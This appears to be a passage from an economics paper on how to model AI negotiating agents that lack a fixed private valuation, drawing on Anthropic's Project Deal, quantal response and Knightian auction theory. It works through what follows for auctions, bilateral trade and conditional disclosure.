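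He also couldn't be sure that 70 was the principal's real limit. Liang and Xu make a similar point about patience. Their instructions state how much value each side loses with every round of delay, and a principal can state a figure other than her true one. In their main experiment, the stated figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. Writing an agent's instructions is therefore part of the negotiation, and the principal may have chosen the numbers in them for their effect.

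Models differ in how exactly they use a supplied number, even when the rules reward honesty. Albayaydh and Zhao gave two models a valuation and entered them in an auction where the best strategy is to bid exactly that amount. One model did so in all 30 trials, while the other usually bid close to its valuation but matched it in only one trial.

### Principals who give no number

A principal may just ask for "a decent bicycle at a good price". The agent then has to estimate her limit from what it knows about her and the market, and Ford and colleagues found that such estimates can change with the form of the question. There is also no supplied limit to check the result against, so if the agent pays 75, she may be annoyed but can't point to an instruction that it broke.

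The best public evidence on such cases comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial with real owners and belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The answers went into each agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, and the agents traded for a week in the company's chat system without anyone's prior approval of the deals. In the market whose deals the employees honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

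Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* also has agents trade for customers and businesses, in transactions such as food orders. But it is a simulation with entirely synthetic data, so no real owner had to explain a price to an agent.

In *Project Deal*, sellers gave their agents asking prices, which weren't necessarily the lowest prices they would accept. The agent had to guess how far below the asking price the owner would go. One seller's agent advertised a broken folding bicycle at around $75 but said the price was negotiable. The buyer's agent had announced that it could pay up to $100. They settled on $65.

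Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, about half the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. When Haiku represented the seller of the folding bicycle, the same buyer got it for $38. Across 161 items that sold more than once, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. The owners' wishes were the same each time, so the difference came from the model.

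The prices sellers named in their interviews affected the results more than their instructions about bargaining style. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic controlled for asking price, aggressive instructions had no detectable effect. An agent may therefore make better use of a specific price than of a general instruction to bargain hard.

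Some agents had very little information to work from. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had apparently guessed his taste correctly, but a second snowboard is worth much less to someone who owns the first. Another employee told her agent to buy itself one gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. She set the limit and the model chose the item, which is the closest any of these trials comes to a purchase based on the agent's own valuation. But a single purchase can't establish that the agent would choose the same thing again or pay the same price.

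A similar doubt applies to the owners. *Project Deal* doesn't report the lowest price the folding bicycle's owner would have taken. If it was $30, the Haiku agent made a poor bargain at $38, and if it was $50, the agent sold the bicycle for $12 too little.

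## How to model an agent without a fixed valuation

Economists could accept all of these findings and still keep the standard model of bargaining. Zhang and colleagues call private price limits a "canonical abstraction" in *TERMS-Bench*, but an agent's type in that model can include far more than one number.

### Putting everything into the type

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, point out that Harsanyi originally let a type determine a player's strategy as well as the payoffs. The type of a language-model agent could therefore include its price limit, the rest of its context, its persona and even the random seed, from which the software generates its random draws. The weights, context and seed determine the agent's answer to every offer, apart from small effects of the hardware. On this account, an agent that accepts 68 on one run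 and refuses it on the next isn't inconsistent, because the two runs have different types.

No experiment could refute this defence, because every possible pattern of answers corresponds to some type. The defence also doesn't restore the price threshold, since an agent with a given seed may accept 68 and refuse 65.

Valuations are useful largely because economists can apply the same ones to different games. If they estimate from an auction what buyers will pay, they can predict how the same buyers would bargain. Myerson and Satterthwaite could compare bargaining rules because they assumed that new rules leave valuations unchanged. But an AI agent's context includes the rules, because the agent has to be told what they are. If the context is part of the agent's type, changing the rules changes every agent's type, and the old estimates no longer apply.

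Trhlik and colleagues describe a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances". An economist could treat the whole family as the agent's type, defined as a function that gives a value for each context. This type would carry over between games, but it would be no more private than the model's weights, and nobody could work out its values for all the texts an agent might receive.

A common prior also becomes harder to justify. A seller can learn from past sales how buyers' price limits vary, but there is no comparable record of contexts. The assumption of a common prior was controversial even for human players. Albrecht and colleagues report, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that the early dispute over Harsanyi's games centred on whether players know the true distribution of types. Many models also assume that buyers' types are independent. *Do Language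 Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) notes that people who delegate to the same model may inherit the same strategic biases. Their agents' types would then be correlated.

With a type this large, a seller who discovers the buyer's price limit has learned only a small part of the buyer's type. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 as a seller kept 88% of the gains from trade against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% against another copy of o3, although both buyers had the same limits for the same products.

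### One value with noise

A simpler model keeps a single valuation and lets the agent make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that players choose better options more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best, and that they expect others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the others' actual choice probabilities. As the errors shrink, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

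A buyer with valuation v gains v − p by accepting a price p and nothing by refusing it. In the most common version of the model, the buyer's probability of accepting is

```
P(accept at price p) = e^(λ(v − p)) / (e^(λ(v − p)) + 1)
                     = 1 / (1 + e^((p − v)/s)),   where s = 1/λ
```

This is the logistic curve an experimenter would use to estimate an effective threshold. A large λ means the buyer rarely makes mistakes.

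Consider a seller with a cost of 40 who can make only one offer. If the buyer accepts every price up to exactly 70, he offers 70 and earns 30. If acceptance instead follows the logistic curve with v = 70 and s = 5, the buyer accepts 70 only half the time, and that offer earns 15 on average. The seller should maximise (p − 40) × P. A small increase in price gains him P per unit when the buyer accepts, but it also lowers the probability of acceptance by P(1 − P)/5 per unit. His best offer balances the two effects:

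```
P = (p − 40) × P(1 − P)/5,   so   (p − 40)(1 − P) = 5

At p = 63.5:       P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)) = 0.786
Check:             23.5 × 0.214 = 5.0
Average earnings:  23.5 × 0.786 = 18.5
```

He should therefore offer about 63.5, which is 6.5 below the buyer's valuation.

The size of the noise depends partly on the sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with what the buyer wants. If the agent answers with a single word, halving the temperature halves s and leaves the 50% point at 70. The seller's best offer then rises to about 64.6 and his average earnings to 22.1. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) warn against treating λ as a measure of how rational a model is, because it depends on temperature and on the units of the payoffs. A λ of 0.2 with payoffs in dollars becomes 0.002 with payoffs in cents. A λ estimated from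 bicycle sales also doesn't establish how sharply the same agent would respond to the price of a car.

The model can also fit too much. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that unless the researcher restricts the noise, the model can match any choice probabilities in a given game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. For example, if a buyer would gain 10 by accepting but refuses 80% of the time, the model can match this with a random bonus for refusing that is +15 with probability 0.8 and −60 with probability 0.2. The bonus averages zero, but the buyer prefers to refuse whenever it is +15. Haile and colleagues also show that such bonuses can be treated as private information about payoffs, which turns quantal response back into a game where each player's type includes the bonuses.

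The logistic version is more restrictive because it requires a buyer to accept more than half the time whenever accepting brings a gain. Haile and colleagues recommend testing the model across related games, with assumptions about how the noise may vary between them. A seller could estimate the curve for an agent with a limit of 70, then check whether the same s predicts the agent's answers when its limit is 90.

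Some capable AI models respond to price roughly as this model requires. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), AI models voted on a tax to benefit a watershed. When the tax reached $3,000 a year, the share of yes votes fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. But Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, including at $3,000 a year for someone earning $75,000, so a logistic curve can't be used to estimate a threshold from its votes. Reusens and colleagues likewise found that logit models explained the hotel choices of larger AI models better than those of smaller ones.

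Noise around a single value explains less well why Ford and colleagues found discrepancies between ways of asking, since these remained after averaging over repeated answers. The noise model also has trouble explaining broken limits if its formal payoffs are taken literally. Bergemann and colleagues assign a payoff of minus infinity to any deal beyond the limit, so such a deal has zero probability at every level of noise, yet GPT-4.1 sometimes sold below its limit.

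### Several values

Foster's experiment shows how a fixed habit can look like random choice. It used matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two actions. One player wins if the picks match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. In one version, equilibrium requires both players to choose each action half the time, and six language models that reasoned before answering came close to that overall. But when playing as the matcher, Gemma 4 31B chose the first action listed in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so at least 96% of the time. Their choices split evenly only because Foster listed each action first in half the prompts.

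A buyer's agent could likewise have a threshold of 60 under one wording of the offer and 90 under another, with the two wordings equally common. A mixture model represents this buyer with two thresholds and a probability for each. A seller who can't see which threshold applies should consider only 60 and 90, because any price in between loses the same sales as 90 and earns less on the others.

```
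Offer 60:  1 × (60 − 40)   = 20
Offer 90:  0.5 × (90 − 40) = 25
```

He offers 90 and earns 25 on average. Offering 75, the average threshold, would also fail half the time and earn only 17.5.

If the seller can see the wording, he can offer 60 or 90 to match it and earn 35 on average. If he can choose the wording, he can earn 50 every time. Sellers often decide how to describe an offer and what to list first, so treating such effects as noise could leave a buyer highly vulnerable to exploitation.

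The mixture model fits several of the earlier results. Trhlik and colleagues call the shifts they found between writing tasks "structured, not stochastic". Chawla and colleagues fitted multiple orderings, which are a mixture by construction, although unequal noise may explain some of the same data. The evidence doesn't always favour pure habit over noise. For example, when Gemma 4 had to answer without reasoning first, it chose the first-listed action in only 78% of its replies.

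Noise and multiple values can also occur together. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) includes mixed logit among the models for choices of this kind, in which the weights a chooser puts on price and other features vary and each choice is also noisy. Such a mixture can be hard to distinguish from a single value with more noise. If a buyer's threshold is 60 or 90 equally often, with s = 5 around each, acceptance is about 75% at a price of 60, 50% at 75 and 25% at 90. A single, noisier logistic curve can match all three figures. At a price of 50, the mixture gives 94% acceptance and the single curve 86%, but it would take a hundred or more trials at that price to tell them apart reliably.

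### A range without probabilities

Sometimes there may be no sensible odds to assign. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2018), in *Knightian Auctions*, ask how a bidder could be sure that something is worth exactly $17,975 to him and not $18,001. Their bidders know only a set of candidate valuations. They take the idea from the economists Frank Knight and Truman Bewley, who allowed a decision-maker to have a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Since a bidder can replace each distribution with its average, the set of distributions becomes a set of numbers. Chiesa and colleagues measure its width by

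```
δ = (highest − lowest) / (highest + lowest)
```

If a buyer's candidate valuations run from 60 to 80, δ is 20/140, or 0.14, which means they all lie within about 14% of the midpoint, 70. Chiesa and colleagues think δ could easily exceed 0.5 for a firm bidding for a 25-year exclusive licence to make solar panels. GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over a car, regardless of which option came first. Its candidate valuations for the car therefore lie between $1,000 and $10,000, so its δ is at most 9,000/11,000, or 0.82.

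In this model, one of the candidates is the bidder's true valuation, although he may never learn which one. A language-model agent might not have a true valuation. Its preferences would then settle only the choices on which all the candidates agree. They all favour buying below 60 and refusing above 80, but they disagree at prices in between.

This interpretation fits the discrepancies that Ford and colleagues found. If a model's answers imply a value of 60 for a room under one kind of question and 80 under another, and the two don't converge with more repetitions, both are reasonable candidates for its valuation. A mixture would need a probability for each kind of question, but the person asking decides which kind to use. The model could also have a single value that it reports with a consistent bias.

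An agent without a settled preference must still respond to offers, and its responses will look noisy. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will appear imperfectly rational, because she may choose differently on different occasions.

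Small price changes might help distinguish this case from noise around one value. A buyer with a valuation of 70 and s = 5 accepts a price of 71 about 45% of the time and a price of 69 about 55%. A buyer with no settled preference between 60 and 80 may accept both prices equally often. Experimenters could also let the agent answer that it can't decide, as Mahajan and colleagues did when they allowed "equal" and "depends".

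Now suppose the seller knows that the threshold is somewhere from 60 to 80 but has no probabilities. If he asks more than 60, he may be refused and earn nothing. If he asks 60, he is sure to earn 20, and any lower price earns less. A cautious seller therefore asks 60. He would also ask 60 if he considered every threshold from 60 to 80 equally likely, because his average earnings at a price p in that range would be (p − 40)(80 − p)/20, which is highest at p = 60.

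### Deciding without a prior

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed this rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. It often leaves ties. If the seller's cost is 65 instead of 40, the worst outcome at every price from 65 to 80 is no sale, so the rule doesn't choose between those prices.

*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) breaks such ties by the best possible outcome. The seller with a cost of 65 then asks 80, because he could earn 15. This tie-breaking rule makes the predictions very sensitive to cost. A seller with a cost of 59 asks 60 to secure a gain of 1, while a seller with a cost of 60 can't secure any gain and asks 80.

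Nehama applies the rule to sales in which both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose each side knows only that the buyer's value is between 20 and 40 and the seller's is between 10 and 30. In one equilibrium, everyone names either 15 or 35. Buyers who value the item above 35 name 35, because they gain from a sale whichever price the seller names and don't want to risk missing it. Other buyers can't guarantee themselves a gain, so they name 15 and hope to meet a seller who does the same. Sellers with values up to 15 name 15, and the rest name 35.

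A buyer with a value of 30 therefore offers 15, a seller with a value of 20 asks for 35, and they fail to trade, although a trade would have produced a gain of 10. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, prices vary smoothly with each side's value, whereas here a buyer makes the same offer for every value from 20 to 35. Removing the prior thus changes the form of the prediction as well as the numbers. The result still requires each side to know its own value.

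A seller without a prior might minimise his greatest possible regret instead of using the worst-case rule. His regret is the difference between what he earns and what he could have earned had he known the buyer's threshold. If the threshold is between 60 and 80, he offers 60 under either rule. If it is between 60 and 100, the worst-case rule still gives 60, but he would regret that offer by 40 if the buyer's threshold were 100. Offering 70 reduces his greatest possible regret to 30. We therefore can't predict his offer from the range alone.

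### The cost of using the wrong model

The seller with a cost of 40 has four different best offers, depending on the kind of buyer he thinks he faces. The table gives his average earnings from each offer if he is right and if he is wrong. The last column gives the least he could earn.

| Offer | Exact threshold of 70 | Noisy threshold around 70 | Threshold of 60 or 90, equal odds | Threshold anywhere from 60 to 80, worst case |
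|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 17.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 63.5 | 23.5 | 18.5 | 11.8 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.9 | 25 | 0 |

A seller who assumes an exact threshold does badly if the buyer is noisy, because the seller asks for the buyer's entire gain and loses half the sales. An offer of 90 is best against the mixture but earns almost nothing from a buyer with a threshold near 70. An offer of 60 earns within 10 of the best offer in every column. This depends on the numbers, however. If the mixture's lower threshold were 45 instead of 60, an offer of 60 would earn only 10 on average, while 90 would still earn 25.

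### Types that are behaviours

The seller could also treat each of these buyers as a hypothesis and see which one best predicts the answers he gets. Albrecht and colleagues study this approach, defining a type as a "blackbox" program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. Such a program may contain a valuation, but the seller needs only its predictions.

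Suppose a seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to be either of two programs. One is a stingy dealer that accepts a price of 80 with probability 0.1, and the other is an eager collector that accepts it with probability 0.6. If the buyer refuses 80, the probability that it is the dealer rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. After a second refusal at the same price, it rises to 84%.

This calculation assumes that the same program answers every time. If the agent switches at random between dealer and collector, it accepts 35% of such offers in the long run. A seller who keeps multiplying probabilities as usual will become almost certain that he faces the collector, whose 60% acceptance rate fits the record slightly better than the dealer's 10%. He will then expect far too many acceptances. Albrecht and colleagues identify conditions under which the usual method fails this way and study alternatives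 that can recognise changing types. They had used changing types in an earlier experiment, in case human participants switched between simple strategies.

This approach still needs a list of programs and a prior over them, and Albrecht and colleagues found that the prior can significantly affect long-run payoffs. But a seller can build the list by testing copies of the models that buyers commonly use, which is easier than discovering what each buyer wants. He can also test during the negotiation whether the buyer's true behaviour is missing from the list.

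Pechon-Elkins and Chun provide some evidence for describing models by their behaviour. Their language models played a bluffing game in which each player received a secret number from 1 to 6, claimed to have that number or a higher one, and could challenge the other's claim. Bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73% across models. A single rate fitted to each language model predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response model they tried. For this game, however, they fitted λ with payoffs from an earlier, inaccurate description of the rules, which may have put quantal response at a disadvantage. Framing also mattered, since redescribing the game raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. A behavioural type may therefore also need to specify how the agent responds to framing.

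*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) also uses behavioural types to explain who gives way in a negotiation. Its stubborn types always demand the same share, accept that share or more, and refuse anything less. Ordinary players can pretend to be stubborn. Players are uncertain about their opponent's strategy, but everyone knows what the deal is worth to each side.

Suppose both sides know that the bicycle is worth 40 to the seller and 70 to the buyer. The buyer insists on a price of 52 and the seller on 58, so each demands 60% of the gains. Each minute of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%. A side that concedes gets 40% of the gains, so it loses 0.4% of the gains by waiting another minute. If the other side concedes first, the side that waited gets an extra 20% of the gains. An ordinary player is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when the other side concedes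 at a rate of 0.4/20, or 2% a minute.

The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. In equilibrium, both sides must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn. If the buyer had a 10% chance of being stubborn at the start, the seller would become certain after −ln(0.1)/0.02, or about 115 minutes. If the seller's chance was only 1%, the buyer would need about 230 minutes. The seller makes up the difference by giving in at the start with probability 90%. A modest difference in reputation therefore usually gets the buyer her price at once, even though neither side has private information about values.

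Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model with people and found that they did imitate the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced. With software agents, a principal can create a real stubborn type by hard-coding a maximum price of 52. A seller who can read the code knows the buyer isn't bluffing, and does best to accept 52 and gain 12. But the seller can also hard-code a minimum of 58. If both principals commit this way before seeing the other's program, the agents will never trade, even though everyone knows they could have shared gains of 30.

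## Which results on auctions and disclosure survive

Economists recommend rules for auctions and trades based on proofs that they work well, and most of these proofs assume that each party knows its own valuation. If a party is a language-model agent with only a range of acceptable prices, some of these guarantees weaken gradually as the range widens, while others fail outright.

### Bidding in a second-price auction

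In a second-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bicycle is worth 70 to a bidder. Her bid affects whether she wins, but not the price she pays. Bidding 65 instead of 70 would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between 65 and 70, and she would then miss the chance to buy the bicycle for less than it is worth to her. Bidding 75 would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between 70 and 75, and she would then pay more than the bicycle is worth to her. Bidding 70 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid whatever her rivals do. She needs no beliefs about them, so the result doesn't require a common prior.

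A bidder in a second-price auction does need to know her own valuation, such as 70 for a bicycle. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2015) studies bidders who know only a set of candidate valuations. Suppose a bidder's candidates run from 60 to 80 and the highest rival bid is 65. She would win with a bid of 80 but not with a bid of 60. If she wins, she pays 65, which gives her a gain of 15 if the bicycle is worth 80 to her and a loss of 5 if it is worth 60. Neither bid is better under every candidate valuation, so she has no dominant strategy.

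Some bids are still mistakes. If the candidate valuations run from 60 to 80, bidding 55 instead of 60 changes the result only when the highest rival bid lies between them, and winning at that price would be a gain under every candidate. Similar reasoning rules out bids above 80. Economists call the remaining bids undominated, and they are exactly those from the lowest candidate to the highest. A bidder whose candidates are 4, 7 and 21 could therefore bid 9, although 9 isn't a candidate. If this bidder judged every outcome by its worst case, it would bid 4.

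### How much the auction can lose

With such bidders, the bicycle may go to someone who values it less than a rival does. Let δ be the width of the widest candidate range, now measured in money rather than relative to the midpoint. If Ann outbids Bob, her bid is at most δ above the bicycle's worth to her, and his is at most δ below its worth to him. The bicycle is therefore worth at most 2δ less to Ann than to Bob.

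The Vickrey auction applies the second-price idea to several identical goods. Chiesa and colleagues prove that if each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, the total value of m goods to the winners is at most 2mδ below the maximum. If ten goods are worth about a million dollars each and every range is $100 wide (δ = $100), the loss is at most $2,000.

The loss can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose a good is worth 90 or 100 to one bidder and 100 or 110 to another. If both bid 100 and the tie goes to the first bidder, the good may be worth 90 to the winner and 110 to the loser.

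The bound holds whichever candidate is the true valuation, so it still applies to an agent with no true valuation, as long as the agent bids within its range. The width of the range is a bigger problem. GPT-4o's answers placed a car's value between $1,000 and $10,000. With a range that wide, the bound permits a loss of $18,000, so it guarantees nothing.

### Why asking for the whole range doesn't help

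An auctioneer might ask bidders for their full range instead of one number. Another theorem in the same paper rules out most of the benefit. Suppose reporting one's true range is always a dominant strategy, and consider a bidder who might have the range 0 to 2 or the range 1 to 3. If the bicycle is worth 1.5, both ranges contain its value, so neither report can do better than the other. The same is true if it is worth 1.8. If q is the chance of winning after a report and p is the expected payment, then

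```
1.5 × q(first) − p(first) = 1.5 × q(second) − p(second)
1.8 × q(first) − p(first) = 1.8 × q(second) − p(second)
```

Subtracting one line from the other gives q(first) = q(second), so the payments must be equal too. The same argument gives equality between the ranges 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, and so on up to 1,000 to 1,002. If all these ranges are possible, a bidder's report can't affect their own chance of winning.

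Suppose ten bidders all report a range of 0 to 2. At least one of them has at most a 10% chance of winning. If the bicycle is actually worth 1,000 or more to that bidder, their chance is still at most 10%, and the bicycle's expected worth to the winner is at most 102. The argument fails if the possible ranges don't overlap, because an auctioneer can then treat each range as a single value.

Auctioneers who want good results therefore have to accept rules that leave bidders without a dominant strategy. Among auctions with such rules, the Vickrey auction's maximum loss of 2mδ is hard to improve on. For n bidders with suitably overlapping ranges, every auction with a finite number of possible bids can lose almost 2mδ(1 − 1/n). This is 90% of the Vickrey maximum with ten bidders but only half with two, so a better auction for two bidders might exist.

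### Different goods sold together

The result changes when the goods differ and bidders can bid separately on every combination. The standard rule for such combinatorial auctions, the VCG mechanism, chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids and charges each bidder the amount by which their presence lowers the total for everyone else. If bidders know their valuations, honest bidding is again dominant. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Analysis of the VCG Mechanism in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that with two uncertain bidders and m goods, undominated bids can lose at least (2^m − 3)δ.

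In an example of the construction with δ = 10, Ann and Bob bid on a bicycle, a lamp and a mug. Ann wants any one of the three, and extra items add little, so each of the seven possible combinations is worth between 95 and 105 to her. She bids 100 for the bicycle, 110 for the lamp, 120 for the mug, 130, 140 and 150 for the three pairs, and 160 for everything. Bob values the full set at 155 to 165 and the smaller combinations much less, and he bids the bottom of each range. Ann's 160 is the highest total, so she gets everything and pays 155, although it is worth at most 105 to her. The loss is at least 50, or 5δ.

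No other bid is at least as good as Ann's in every case, even though hers seems absurd. Suppose Bob's bids let her have the lamp for nothing or the mug for 9. If the mug is worth 105 and the lamp 95, she should take the mug, and she gets it only if she bids over 9 more for it than for the lamp. A similar case justifies each of the other steps of 10, and together they raise her bid for the full set to 160. The number of steps grows with the number of combinations, which roughly doubles with each extra good.

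A sensible bidder might avoid this trap. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization*, consider bidders who minimise their maximum possible regret. Ann's bid of 160 could lead her to pay almost 160 for goods worth 95, a regret of nearly 65. If she bid 100 for every combination, her regret could never exceed 10. With n bidders who each choose a single bid this way, the loss is at most 2δ times the smaller of n and m. The table compares the results for two bidders.

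| Number of goods | Identical goods, undominated bids | Different goods, undominated bids | Different goods, least-regret bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 4δ | Can reach δ or more | At most 4δ |
| 3 | At most 6δ | Can reach 5δ or more | At most 4δ |
| 5 | At most 10δ | Can reach 29δ or more | At most 4δ |
| 10 | At most 20δ | Can reach 1,021δ or more | At most 4δ |

An auctioneer who sells different goods to AI agents would therefore need to know both how wide the agents' ranges are and how the agents choose within them.

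### Efficient trade between two parties

Part of this carries over to a sale between one buyer and one seller. In *Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) prove that when a valuation is a single number, a party unsure of its value will still report a number within its range of candidates, under any rule that would make honesty the only safe choice if it knew its value. For example, a computer could draw a random price between 0 and 100 after both sides have stated their limits, and allow the sale if the price falls between them. A buyer whose candidate values run from 60 to 80 would state a limit in that range. But if the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 70, only 30% of draws lead to a sale.

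Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary, unsubsidised rule is ex post efficient, meaning that the buyer gets the item whenever she values it more than the seller does, and the seller keeps it whenever he values it more. One way to make both sides honest is to charge the buyer the seller's stated limit and pay the seller the buyer's stated limit. Neither can then improve the price by lying, but if the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 70, somebody else has to supply the missing 30, which is the entire gain from the trade. If both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, this subsidy averages 16.67, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller average subsidy is enough.

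Without a subsidy, the best rules for this case allow a sale only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25, and they realise 84% of the possible gains. With other beliefs the share can be lower. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) proved that letting either the buyer or the seller name the price, whichever works better, always secures at least 10% of the gains. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best rules always achieve at least half of the gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

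The impossibility proof assumes that each party knows its own valuation, that the valuations are independent, and that both parties are risk-neutral, with each party's payoff being the sum of the item's worth to it and its money. It also assumes that every value in two overlapping ranges is possible. If the seller's limit could only be 10 or 40 and the buyer's only 0 or 30, a fixed price of 20 would produce every worthwhile trade. Principals who type limits into instructions may favour round numbers, but the impossibility still holds if every number in between has even a small chance of being the limit.

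The assumption about money also matters. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade is possible if the parties' utility doesn't respond too strongly to their private information. A later version adds that enough risk aversion also makes it possible, at levels that fit empirical estimates. An AI agent could depart further from the assumption by not caring about the price at all, as long as it stays within its limit. Two such agents could tell each other their limits and trade whenever possible. Some of Shah and colleagues' agents came close to this by revealing their limits, but their principals got poor prices and would have reason to replace them.

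Delegating to an AI agent doesn't by itself avoid Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result. Their proof covers every equilibrium of every bargaining game, because a coordinator could ask both parties for their valuations and then carry out the strategies they would have used. Writing instructions for an AI agent is one such strategy, so some worthwhile trades will still fail if the principals know their valuations and the other assumptions hold. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the impossibility to parties whose beliefs about each other needn't be correct, though it cites a result by Kneeland that efficiency is achievable if the designer accepts any of a set of outcomes instead of specifying one.

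### What "efficient" means without a settled value

If the principals have no settled valuations, or the agents don't represent anyone, the definition of efficiency has to change. Suppose the buyer's candidate valuations run from 60 to 80. A sale is efficient if the seller's limit is 40 and inefficient if it is 85, whichever candidate one uses. If the limit is 65, a sale creates 15 of value if the buyer's valuation is 80 but destroys 5 if it is 60, so the candidates don't determine whether the sale is efficient.

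One could call a rule efficient if it gets every settled case right, which is an easier standard to meet. Suppose each side has a range of candidate valuations 25 wide and bargains as though the middle of the range were its valuation, and the middles are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. When both sides name a price, the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe leads to a sale exactly when the buyer's middle is at least 25 above the seller's. Whenever all the buyer's candidates are above all the seller's, the middles are more than 25 apart, so the sale goes through. The rule therefore gets every settled case right, but it avoids the impossibility only by changing what counts as a failure. The agents trade no more often than before, and the trades they miss are no longer counted because a sale would be worthwhile on some of the candidates and not on others.

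### Disclosing a type only to a safe counterpart

Myerson and Satterthwaite's parties can claim any valuation they like. DiGiovanni and Clifton obtain efficient trade by assuming that a party can prove its type. For the bicycle, both principals could submit this program:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    disclose my limit
    if buyer's limit >= seller's limit: trade halfway between them
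    else: no trade
else:
    disclose nothing and refuse to trade
```

With limits of 60 and 40, the bicycle sells for 50, although the sale would fall through if both sides named a price. A buyer who disclosed her limit of 60 to every seller would often face an asking price of 60. Here she discloses it only to a program bound to split the gains, and anyone who submits a different program learns nothing and gets no deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each type of player at least what it could expect if the others tried to punish it.

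Unconditional proof is sometimes enough, because if strong parties gain by proving their strength, everyone will assume that a silent party is weak. But the proof may also expose other information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of a country whose army is either strong or weak, and whose defences have a hidden weak point. Inspectors who assess the army will also discover the weak point.

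Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and the country wins 60% of the time with a strong army and 20% with a weak one. A rival who thinks a strong army is less than two-thirds likely does best to offer 10. A strong country refuses and fights, which is worth 50 to it and 30 to the rival. If the country admitted inspectors, the rival would raise the offer to 50 but also attack the weak point, so the country prefers war. The country can instead make admitting inspectors conditional on the rival's program being committed to offering a strong country 60 and not attacking. The rival then keeps 40, and each side is 10 better off than in a war.

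Requiring identical programs is fragile, because a difference in one comment would prevent a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that runs the other program to check whether the other would disclose and cooperate. To avoid an endless loop of programs running each other, the program cooperates without checking with a small probability ε. This makes it slightly exploitable. If ε is 1% and no player can gain more than 100, cheating gains at most about 2.

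The step that needs a verifiable type comes after the programs have accepted each other. A buyer with a limit of 70 facing a seller with a limit of 40 should pay 55, but if she could disclose a limit of 42, she would pay 41. Comparing the programs wouldn't expose this, because she would be running the agreed program with a false input. DiGiovanni and Clifton rule this out by assuming that whatever a player discloses must be consistent with its true type. That assumption is reasonable for the size of an army, which inspectors can count, but much less reasonable for how much somebody values a bicycle.

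### What an agent could prove

An agent built on a language model could disclose three things that exist as text or behaviour.

| Disclosure | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's written limit | The number she gave the agent | Whether she would pay more, and whether the agent obeys |
| The full instructions | Everything she told the agent at the start | Wishes she omitted or misstated, and how the model will respond |
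| The acceptance rule | How likely the agent is to accept each offer tested | What the bicycle is worth to her or to the agent |

Suppose both sides can prove their written limits, ordinary code enforces those limits, and the programs trade at the midpoint between them. A principal who would pay 70 then has a reason to write a lower number. She is in the same position as a buyer in the game where both sides name a price and trade at the average, so she understates her limit as that buyer would, and some worthwhile sales fail. With verification, the misstatement occurs in the agent's instructions instead of its message, and the inefficiency is as large as before.

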